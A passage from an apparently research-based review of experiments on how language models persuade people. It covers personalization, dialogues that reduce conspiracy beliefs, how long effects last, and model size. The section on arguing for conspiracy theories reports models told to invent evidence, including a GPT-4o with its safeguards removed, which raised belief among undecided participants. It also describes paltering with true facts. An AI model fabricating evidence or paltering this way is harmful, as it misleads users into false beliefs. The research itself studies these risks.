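| Wei and colleagues | 24 | 9.5 | 1.0 to 17.8 |
| Xi and colleagues, combined profile | 813 | 3.2 | 0.3 to 6.2 |
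| Lin and colleagues, Poland | 2,118 | 0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The larger the study, the smaller the estimated gain from tailoring. The studies also differ in their topics and in the information they used, so knowing someone's pulse may help more than knowing their party affiliation. But the same pattern would appear if the true gain is small everywhere and small studies attract attention mostly when they overestimate it. Four studies are too few to choose between these explanations. The largest study has by far the narrowest interval, so its estimate deserves the most weight for conversations about politics.

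### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

By 2024, researchers already disagreed about how much tailoring adds, mostly on the basis of static messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported evidence that it helps. In one of its studies, participants saw messages from politicians that ChatGPT had written to appeal to liberals or to conservatives, and they found messages that fitted their own ideology more persuasive. For each standard deviation more liberal they were, participants were willing to give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician who used liberal messages rather than conservative ones.

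In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) presented four studies of personalized political advertisements. They warned that generative AI, combined with software that infers personality from what people read, could become a "manipulation machine" that needs no human input.

Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to people's demographic details did not make them more persuasive. They agreed with critics that this did not prove AI cannot personalize effectively. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), they repeat that they had tested only one model and one prompting method, and that their result was more likely a lower bound than an upper bound. Hackenburg's much larger experiments of 2025 support this only slightly, as they found a gain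 above zero but below one point. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Testing liberal messages against conservative ones measures the difference between a good match and a bad one. But a persuader who knows nothing about the audience would normally send a generic message rather than a badly matched one. Suppose a matched appeal and a generic appeal each raise $50, while a mismatched appeal raises $48. The matched appeal raises $2 more than the mismatched one, but no more than the generic appeal, so tailoring has added nothing.

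Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested all three kinds of message. They collected short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5. Some posts were generic, and others each addressed one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants saw both posts meant for people like them and posts meant for very different people. Each participant could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities.

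In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, but posts aimed at the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, personalized posts attracted an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, generic posts 11.1 per cent and wrongly targeted posts 11.0 per cent. Personalized posts therefore raised about 23 per cent more than generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Money given to one charity could not go to another, so the experiments measured how people divided their money more than how generous they were.

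AI may have contributed little to the gain in the second experiment. The 13.7 per cent figure combines human and AI posts. Caffier and colleagues reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote for their own demographic group and competed for a bonus. Participants in the second experiment rated the persuasiveness of personalized AI posts at 4.93 out of 7 and generic ones at 4.94. Wrongly targeted AI posts scored 4.55, so the clearest effect of tailoring was to lower ratings when the targeting was wrong.

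In their advertising study, Meguellati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one-line phone advertisements aimed at people high in openness (interest in new ideas and experiences) or in neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The study did not include a generic message. Participants high in openness rated the product in the openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from other participants. Participants high in neuroticism rated the product in the neuroticism advertisement slightly lower than others did, although this difference could be due to chance.

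These comparisons are between different people reading the same advertisement. People high in openness may like new phones more and so rate any advertisement for one more highly. To measure the gain from tailoring, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign them to see either the tailored advertisement or an ordinary one.

### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Some people are easier to persuade in general, and some messages are stronger in general. The *fit* between a message and a person is the number of points the message gains or loses with that person beyond these two general effects.

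Researchers disagree about whether a message's fit varies much from person to person, as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* acknowledges. It cites an analysis of 59 experiments on political advertising, in which Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found small effects regardless of the message or who received it.

Suppose a persuader has eight messages that work equally well on average, and the fit of each message to any one person varies independently around zero, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the persuader could predict fit perfectly and always chose the best message for each person, the average fit would be 1.42σ, since 1.42 is the average of the largest of eight random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Using one of the eight messages on everybody would give an average fit of zero, so perfect tailoring would add 1.42σ.

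Real predictions are imperfect. Let r be the correlation between predicted fit and actual fit, so that r = 1 means perfect prediction and r = 0 means guessing. The message with the best predicted fit will usually turn out less suitable than it looked, and the average gain falls to

gain = 1.42 × r × σ.

| Spread of fit (σ) | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
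| 3 points | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 points | 14.2 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The British estimate, a gain of 0.43 points, appears twice in the table. People may barely differ in which messages suit them (σ = 1) while the model predicts fit moderately well (r = 0.3), or they may differ more (σ = 3) while the model predicts badly (r = 0.1). A spread of 10 points with almost useless predictions (r = 0.03) would give the same gain.

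If σ is 1 point, even perfect knowledge of every person would add only 1.4 points, but if σ is 10, better data or better predictions could eventually add 14, which is more than the average effect in most of these experiments. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from an estimate of the average gain. They would need to measure σ directly, for example by trying many messages on the same people across many issues.

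The formula also shows why a short profile may not help much. A model given only someone's age, gender and party can predict only the part of fit that varies with those facts. If they account for 10 per cent of the variation in fit, the correlation r can be at most 0.32, the square root of that share. Tailoring would then add at most 0.45σ.

The multiplier grows slowly as the number of messages increases. With perfect prediction, it rises from 1.42 for eight messages to 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. A language model can write a thousand messages very cheaply, but the benefit of choosing among them still depends on r.

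The calculation favors tailoring by assuming that all eight messages are equally strong on average. If one message is far better than the rest for almost everyone, a persuader who doesn't tailor can use that one, and tailoring adds little. The success of facts and evidence in the British experiments suggests that some approaches have a general advantage. But the calculation may also underestimate tailoring, because a model in conversation can write a new argument around a detail of someone's life and keep adjusting it, rather than pick from a fixed list.

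### What the comparison groups already had

These experiments can show only a limited amount about individual persuasion, partly because the profiles were thin. In the debates, GPT-4 received six demographic facts and a very simple instruction to use them. The researchers expected stronger effects from information about personality and moral values, or from better instructions. None of these experiments tested a model given years of somebody's messages.

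Thin personal data may partly explain the small gains, but it cannot fully explain them. In the British experiments, the model received the participant's own explanation of their opinion, which is probably more useful for changing that opinion than their age or employment status, and the gain was still below one point.

The other, more fundamental objection is that in almost all the experiments that used conversation, the "unpersonalized" model could still respond to what the participant wrote. The gain from a profile was therefore only the gain from knowing something about the participant in advance. Xi and colleagues began every conversation with the participant's main worry about genetically modified food, so somebody worried about wildlife got an answer about wildlife even in the group without personalization.

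In the formula, a profile only adds to the r that the conversation already provides. Suppose σ is 3 points, and a model that knows nothing about the person in advance still reaches r = 0.4 by responding to what they write. If a profile raises r to 0.5, the measured gain from personalization will be 0.43 points, the same as in the UK. But tailoring as a whole would be worth 2.1 points, five times as much, and most of that would come from the dialogue. The values of σ and r are invented, so this example shows only that a small gain from a profile is compatible with a larger gain from individual conversation.

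The Polish experiment came closest to removing both. Lin and colleagues instructed the unpersonalized model to ignore its partner's concerns, arguments and questions, and not to adjust its tone or content to the partner's reactions. It could briefly acknowledge each message before returning to its own points. In one example, the model writes that it understands the conversation concerns important issues for Poland's future, then makes a generic case for Nawrocki.

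Instructing the chatbot to ignore questions shrank the gap between the two groups of voters by only 1.6 points out of 9.9. This is evidence against the idea that responsiveness produces most of the effect, though the interval is wide enough to include a loss of about 60 per cent. The instructions may also have worked imperfectly, since the messages a language model reads are likely to influence its replies even when it is told to ignore them.

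A cleaner test of responsiveness would give some participants a normal conversation with the model and show others the replies it had written to someone else on the same issue. Both groups would read equally long and equally factual arguments, but only the first would get answers to what they had said. Responsiveness should matter most when people hold the same belief for very different reasons, as believers in conspiracy theories often do.

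## What do the dialogues about conspiracy theories show?

In 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, a language model responded directly to the evidence each believer had in mind for a conspiracy theory, and belief fell by about 20 per cent. Earlier attempts to talk believers out of conspiracy theories had achieved little. A popular explanation was that facts would hardly matter to someone who got a sense of control or of being special from a theory. Costello and colleagues suspected instead that the earlier rebuttals had been too generic to address each believer's evidence.

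### Answering each person's own evidence

The participants were Americans on paid survey sites. Each described their theory and the evidence for it in writing. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed this account into one sentence, which the participant rated before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, a computer randomly assigned 60 per cent of the believers to argue with the model about their theory. The rest chatted with it about the US medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats.

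Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The dialogues lasted three rounds and only 8.4 minutes on average, but participants read a good deal because the model's replies were often hundreds of words long.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who had argued with the model than in the control group (95 per cent interval 13.8 to 19.7). The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment (10.1 to 14.7) and 11.0 in another sample, from a survey site with less attentive participants. Belief in politically charged theories also fell, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 US election and 11.8 for Covid-19. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

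Of the people in the first experiment who argued with the model, 27.4 per cent ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. So the conversation moved about 25 in every hundred people from belief to doubt. Someone who started at 55 could pass the midpoint by dropping six points, while someone who started at 100 had to drop more than 50.

Belief also fell in theories that had not come up. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief fell by 3.1 points among people who had argued with the model and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed beforehand, it fell by 9.4 points among those who had argued with the model and by 3.3 points in the control group. The control group's fall is probably drift, but drift is less likely to explain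 the remaining six points. Rebutting one theory seems to have made people a little more sceptical in general.

### A correction to the data

*Science*, which published the study, later attached a warning to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the screening rules in the article differed from those in the analysis code, and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers reported the problem to the journal themselves, and that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

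In September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The original article counted 2,190 believers. In the corrected data, 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second passed the screening, and 2,044 of them rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The main result is still a fall in belief of about 20 per cent.

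Detailed estimates such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the original article. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the first ones in direction and statistical significance and are about the same size. The error therefore matters little for the average, but small differences between subgroups should be interpreted with some extra caution.

### The most committed believers

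Commitment to conspiracy theories can mean being very confident in one, treating it as central to one's view of the world, or believing many at once. Costello and colleagues measured all three, and the results differ by measure.

The effect varied somewhat with participants' initial confidence in their theory, but it did not consistently shrink as confidence rose. It varied more with how important the theory was to their worldview. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, the effect was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4), so it may have been close to zero. Among the tenth of participants who believed most strongly in conspiracy theories generally, it was 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4).

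Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because they are centuries old and often tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. One group argued about their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. A second group talked with it about working from home, and a third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

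Arguing with the model lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the chat about working from home, about the same as in the 2024 experiments. It lowered belief by 9.3 points relative to the warning alone, which implies that the warning itself lowered belief by about four points. Rabb and colleagues take the 9.3-point difference as evidence that participants were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the warning made that answer equally obvious. The argument is good, but people may feel more pressure to concede after a long exchange than after reading one sentence.

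The effect on ratings of the theory was weaker among the quarter of participants with the strongest antisemitic conspiracy beliefs. The conversation also raised favourability towards Jews by 7.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view of them. Across all participants, there was no clear change in favourability.

The study also supports the idea that believers differ in their reasons. Some participants wrote about the Great Replacement, an alleged plot to replace white Christians with other groups. Of the claims they made in its support, 60 per cent were each made by only one person, so a fixed rebuttal would have missed many of them.

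*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans, in which the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election fell most among those who had held it most strongly. This need not contradict the weaker effects found elsewhere. Someone who starts at 95 has more room to fall than someone who starts at 60. A person can also be very sure of a claim about one election without basing their worldview on it.

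None of these studies reached the people who worry researchers most. Someone who organises conspiracy groups or travels to their events is unlikely to spend eight minutes debating a chatbot for a small payment, and the 2024 article does not establish whether the method would work on such people.

### Evidence, rapport and the messenger

Besides presenting evidence, a language model is polite, never tires, and responds seriously to the person's views, and any of these might change the person's mind. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested several such explanations with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation.

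Most of the changes made little difference. The conversations still worked when the model announced that it was trying to change the participant's mind, when the participant was instructed to debate it, when its replies were concise, and even when it only supplied facts and made no other attempt to persuade. They had no detectable effect, however, when the model was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

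If the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Even so, this result is more extreme than the one from the Canadian and Polish elections, where models told to avoid facts lost more than half, but not all, of their effect. Perhaps a model can argue for a candidate by appealing to values but needs facts to talk someone out of a factual belief.

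Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Appeals to values made no significant difference either when Hopkins and colleagues added them to a model that tailored its information to the participant's claims.

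Evidence is necessary, but this doesn't show whether it has to be tailored to the individual, because even a model that "merely supplied facts" was replying to a particular person's claims. The closest test is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which studied 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when conspiracy theories about it were only starting to form. A five-turn conversation lowered belief by 0.38 standard deviations relative to comparison conditions that included a static fact sheet. This favours dialogue, but the extra text may explain part of the difference, as in the British comparison with a 200-word message.

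These experiments are good evidence that a friendly manner doesn't explain the effect of one short conversation. But a relationship has little time to form in eight minutes, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of rapport with a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

### Arguing for the conspiracy theory

If evidence is what persuades people in these dialogues, false evidence might persuade them too. Costello and colleagues tested this in their 2026 experiments, in which models argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. An earlier version of the paper described three experiments with 2,724 Americans. The current version adds a fourth, for a total of 3,996 participants.

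Each participant named a theory, gave reasons for both believing and doubting it, and rated it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The instructions allowed the model to make up evidence in three of the experiments and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other. The table shows how much average belief changed.

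| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Models that were allowed to make things up could raise belief about as much as they could lower it. But GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the final experiment, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

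These experiments had no unpersuaded control group, so the numbers are changes from the starting rating and may include drift. If ratings would have fallen by two points anyway, the true effects for the first model in the table would be +15.6 and −10.1, and the two directions would no longer be about equal. Earlier control groups had shown almost no change, which is why the researchers left one out and why a large distortion is unlikely.

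People also liked the model better when it was promoting the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, found it more collaborative and thought it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among those the model had argued towards the theory. These differences may have arisen because the model was agreeing with suspicions people already had rather than contradicting them.

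### True claims and false conclusions

The instruction to be accurate cut the model's success at promoting conspiracy theories by almost two thirds and barely affected its success at rebutting them. The drop was partly because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to, and often argued against it instead. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

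Leaving them out, the average rise would have been nearly 8 points. Of the roughly 7 points that the instruction removed, then, a little over 3 came from the model changing sides and the rest from weaker arguments. (The paper attributes the loss largely to the model's failure to comply, which seems to give too little weight to the second part.)

That still leaves a rise of nearly 8 points, even though most of what the model said was true. Under the accuracy instruction, 5.9 per cent of the claims it made for a theory were clearly false, compared with 22.8 per cent without that instruction. Checking each claim separately would not detect *paltering*, which is misleading someone with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. For example, a model might correctly report that a government once ran a secret programme and let the reader infer that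 it is running another.

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. With standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its original level.

The new belief was therefore easy to reverse, but under conditions about as favourable as possible. The correction came immediately. Before it, participants read that the AI might have deceived them and confirmed that they understood this. The correcting model also had the full transcript, so it could rebut the specific claims made. A person misled by a chatbot at home would normally have none of these advantages and might never hear a correction.

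### How large were the largest changes?

In the first of the 2026 experiments, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it raised their belief by at least as much. Arguing for a theory increased belief modestly in many people, whereas arguing against it persuaded fewer people but changed their beliefs more. The experiment with newer models showed the same pattern.

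Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, but the limits of the 0-to-100 scale could explain at least part of the pattern. Everyone started between 25 and 75, with an average of 55. Only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, and only people who started at 40 or above could fall by 40. Because the average was above the midpoint, more people probably had room to fall that far than to rise that far. Comparing only participants who started between 40 and 60 would remove this difference.

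Large changes in a rating are fairly common among undecided people: 7 per cent, or one in fourteen, moved 40 points, about three times the average. But a large change in a rating may not mean that the person changed their mind.

One participant was unsure whether the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the theory at 49. After GPT-4o argued for it with invented evidence, they rated it at 99 and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. After a second conversation corrected the first, they rated it at 10. The first conversation's effect was among the largest possible for someone starting near the middle of the scale. The correction more than reversed it in the same sitting, which suggests that the 99 was not a settled conviction, though it might have become one if the survey had ended before the correction.

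People's public statements moved towards the theories less readily than their private ratings did. In the final experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for the theory raised that share by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance. People seem to be more careful about repeating a doubtful claim in public than about agreeing with it in a survey.

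Starting near the middle also matters because a rise of 13.6 points among undecided people, the average in the first experiment, doesn't imply an equal rise among people who already reject a theory. Suppose a rating is a probability, and the evidence in a conversation multiplies a person's odds of believing the theory by a fixed amount. Going from 55 to 68.6 multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The same factor would take a firm disbeliever from 5 to only 8.6. Real people don't update this neatly, and the confident believers of 2024 moved a long way.

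Each set of experiments therefore supports only part of the claim that AI can radicalise people. Some of the 2024 participants moved a long way from firm beliefs, but they had volunteered their reasons, and the model had a large body of accurate evidence to answer them with. The 2026 participants moved towards claims that were mostly false, but they had started out undecided. None of these experiments turned people who firmly rejected a conspiracy theory into believers, or mild believers into fanatics. Costello and colleagues list sowing doubt in sceptics and entrenching believers as next steps for research.

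## How long do the changes last?

How long the changes last depends on what the conversation was about. Two months after people argued with a model about a conspiracy theory, their belief in it was still as low as it had been right after the conversation. When models changed people's views on British policy issues, about 40 per cent of the effect remained after one month. In newer experiments, about 14 per cent remained after five to ten months.

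Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, with both measured against the control group. Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 44. After the conversation the treated group averages 54 and the control group still averages 44. A month later the averages are 50 and 46. The effect has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so retention is 40 per cent. Comparing the treated group only with its own starting average would give 60 per cent, because that includes a two-point rise that also happened in the control group.

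| Topic of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Who returned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories (2024) | 2 months | 529 people, just over two thirds | about 100% |
| UK policy issues (2025) | 1 month | number not in the main article | 36% to 42% |
| US presidential candidates (2025) | over a month | 84% | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
| UK experiments with human rivals (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 people | 14% |

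In the first of their 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate their belief in their conspiracy theory again after ten days and after two months. At two months, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. The immediate effect was 16.8 points, so the interval is consistent with a loss of up to about one seventh of it. By then, 32.1 per cent of the people who had argued with the model and 31.1 per cent of the control group had dropped out, so unequal dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

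The researchers also tried assuming that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief, which left an effect of 12.7 points. But that check put the missing share at 14 per cent, which is close to the dropout after ten days and less than half the dropout after two months. With the two-month figure, 68 per cent of people would keep an average of 16.8 points and the rest would keep nothing, leaving 11.4 points. Retention would then be 68 per cent, still well above the other studies, on an assumption that is probably far too pessimistic. (These figures predate the correction of the data, but Costello and colleagues still report in the corrected archive that the effect remained after two months.)

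In Hackenburg and colleagues' first 2025 experiment, an estimated 36 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on views about British policy remained at follow-up for conversations about ten selected issues, and 42 per cent for conversations about issues drawn from a list of nearly 700. The immediate effect was about 9 points, so 3 or 4 points were left. These estimates cover only people who answered both times, so true retention was lower if those who didn't return had gone back to their old views more often.

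The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. In the first two, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) by the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the AI and human groups returned for the follow-up at similar rates. In the fundraising experiment, the researchers offered participants a new donation decision about four and a half months later and detected no remaining effect from either AI or the professional canvassers.

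### How Lin and colleagues calculated retention

Lin and colleagues report retention only for the US election experiment. Their main figure, 34 per cent, is the slope of a line predicting people's later change from their immediate change, adjusted for their first rating, rather than one effect divided by another. Both changes are measured from the rating before the conversation, the immediate change to the rating after it and the later change to the rating at follow-up. A slope of 1 would mean that people kept all of their change, and a slope of 0 that they kept none. The slope was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), and it fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that the 16 per cent who did not return had gone back to their first rating.

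They preferred this method because it detects small lasting effects more reliably than comparing the two groups at follow-up. When they tried both methods on simulated data with 400 combinations of settings, the slope was statistically significant in 85 per cent of the combinations and the group comparison in 41 per cent.

The simulations, however, count every change during the conversation as an effect of the conversation. Real people's ratings also vary slightly for no particular reason. Someone whose settled preference is 70 might click 60 the first time, 70 after the conversation and 70 again a month later. This looks like a ten-point effect with perfect retention, even if the conversation had no effect.

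Adjusting for the first rating doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the conversation affects nobody, and that every rating is a person's stable preference plus a small random slip. If V is the variance of the preferences and E the variance of the slips, the expected slope is

V / (2V + E),

which is just under one half when the slips are small. A slope of 0.34 is therefore possible with no lasting effect at all. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. They argue that nothing else is likely to have shifted the second and third ratings but not the first, since only about eight minutes separated the first two. A slip in the first rating creates the same pattern, though, and needs no time.

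Comparing the two randomized groups at follow-up avoids this. By that method, 26 per cent of the original 2.9-point gap in candidate preference remained, or about three quarters of a point, which was not statistically significant. The results for stated votes differed so much between the candidates that we can conclude little from the follow-up. The gap in Harris's vote was still 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 immediately after the conversations, while the gap in Trump's vote had gone from 2.2 points to 0.04, with an interval from −2.6 to 2.6. The slope method had given retention of 50 per cent for Harris and 63 per cent for Trump.

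### Why did the change in conspiracy beliefs last?

Even without the US figure, the effects differ widely in how long they last. Changes in conspiracy beliefs had not measurably shrunk after two months, while changes in policy opinions had shrunk by about 60 per cent after one month.

One explanation is that rebutting a specific claim gives a person something new to remember, such as an ordinary reason why a photograph looks odd. An opinion about taxes or immigration rests on many considerations, and a conversation may only bring a few of them to mind for a while. Costello and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to people thinking seriously about the arguments. But the effect of the British conversations faded, even though they were also full of facts and arguments.

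The effect on theories that never came up in the conversation is a partial test of whether durability depends on having heard a specific rebuttal. If it does, this indirect effect should have faded faster than the effect on the theory discussed. Among theories that participants had believed beforehand, the treated and control groups differed by about 6.1 points immediately and 5.3 points two months later (interval 2.3 to 8.4). The indirect effect therefore kept nearly 90 per cent of its size, although the interval is too wide to exclude a substantial loss. Perhaps nothing in the following weeks pushed people back towards those theories.

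Opposing messages might push policy opinions back toward where they started. Immigration and taxes are constantly in the news, and people following an election hear both sides. Someone who has just given up a theory about the moon landings may not hear about it again for months. Contrary arguments can undo a fresh change, as they did when Costello and colleagues made the case for a conspiracy theory and then immediately corrected it. But none of the follow-ups isolated the effect of what participants heard in the meantime, and ordinary forgetting would produce the same fading. An experiment could separate the two by sending opposing arguments to a random half of participants in the weeks after the conversation.

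Participants may also have repeated their earlier answers. In the conspiracy experiment they rated the same sentence up to four times, and people who remembered changing their minds may have wanted to look consistent, which would make the effect seem more durable than it is. But the British researchers also measured the same attitudes again, and their effect still shrank by more than half. Repeated answers could therefore explain the difference only if participants remembered their ratings of conspiracy theories much better. That is possible for the theory they had chosen and described in their own words, but less plausible for the 15 other theories, each of which they rated separately.

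The wording of the follow-up question might matter for a similar reason. Participants rated a one-sentence summary of their own account, and rereading it may have reminded them of the conversation as well as the theory. British participants instead rated statements about an issue that the researchers had assigned to them. Researchers could test whether the wording matters by asking some people about the theory in unfamiliar words, as part of a survey that seems unrelated.

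The kind of belief and later exposure to opposing messages look like the stronger explanations for why some changes last longer than others, but the evidence doesn't separate their effects. The experiments also differed in country, model and type of participant.

### The shape of the decay

If a conversation moves people 10 points and retention after one month is 40 per cent, 4 points remain. If the effect then keeps shrinking at the same rate, 40 per cent of those 4 points, or 1.6 points, will remain after two months. In general, the effect after t months would be

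10 × 0.4^t.

This gives 6.5 points after two weeks and practically nothing after ten months.

Several small studies found little or no decay after two weeks, which does not necessarily contradict such a curve. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation with AI could make 400 people readier to accept that they might be wrong. After 14 days, the effect was 102 per cent of its immediate size. But the interval for the loss extends to about half of the immediate effect, so it includes the 35 per cent loss that the curve predicts.

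Two studies of moral judgment are smaller still. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one in about 50 people. The difference in their effects was about 20 per cent larger after two weeks than immediately after the conversations, but the increase is probably noise. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), the effect of a model programmed to reason from moral duties had partly faded after two weeks, while the effect of one that reasoned from overall consequences had not declined significantly. With about 60 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance.

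The follow-up of the 2026 experiments is harder to reconcile with the curve. Starting from 12.9 points, a loss of 60 per cent every month would leave about 0.1 points after five months and a thousandth of a point after ten. The researchers measured 1.9 points. Either the effect faded quickly at first and then much more slowly, or it faded more slowly from the start. A steady loss of about 17 per cent a month would reduce 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months. The difference matters to anyone trying to influence a decision a month away, because the slower rate would leave more than 10 points by then and the faster rate about 5.

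No experiment has established which curve is right. For policy opinions, each set of experiments provides only an immediate effect and one later effect, and many different curves would fit those two points. Combining the one-month result from 2025 with the later result from 2026 would mix different models, issues and participants. In the conspiracy experiment, which had two follow-ups, the effect did not measurably decay. A good test would randomly assign people to follow-ups after a week, a month, three months and so on, and follow up with each person only once, so that nobody could repeat an answer from an earlier follow-up.

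### Who keeps the change?

Average retention can be 40 per cent even if the typical person keeps none of the change. If a conversation moves a hundred people 10 points each, then a month later all hundred might be 4 points from where they started, or forty might have kept the full 10 points while the other sixty went back to their old views. The average effect is 4 points in both cases, but the large changes last only in the second.

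The same ambiguity applies to the 1.9 points that remained in the 2026 experiments. Everyone might have kept a change of about 2 points, which would hardly matter for any one of them, or about one person in 26 might have kept a change of 50 points while everyone else returned to their starting position.

The spread of ratings at follow-up would barely help to tell these possibilities apart. If ratings normally have a standard deviation of 25 points and 40% of people keep a 10-point change, the standard deviation would rise only to about 25.5. Checking whether the people who moved furthest stayed there is also unreliable, because the largest immediate changes include many careless clicks, which disappear at the next rating whether or not real persuasion lasts. Researchers would need to compare those people with members of the control group whose ratings jumped just as far without any persuasion.

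## Do larger or better-trained models persuade more?

Larger language models persuade people somewhat more than smaller ones, but post-training can matter more than size. In the 2025 UK experiments, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points on the 0 to 100 scale. That is slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

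### Diminishing returns for single messages

The first large test of model size, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared static messages from 24 models. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to probably more than 300 billion. They wrote 720 messages of 150 to 250 words about ten US policy issues. In spring 2024, each of 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher, or nothing.

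A message from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. The two most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The best-fitting curve flattens out even faster than the simple logarithmic line. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, while the logarithmic line implies a gain of 2.9. The data only weakly favour the flatter curve. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the flatter curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic line.

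The flattening may occur because larger models persuade more mainly by getting the basics right. Small models often wrote garbled text, strayed from the topic or failed to argue for the assigned side. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 3 on these basics, and models that scored 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. Once the analysis adjusted for this score, size no longer clearly predicted persuasion. The most advanced models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further on these basics.

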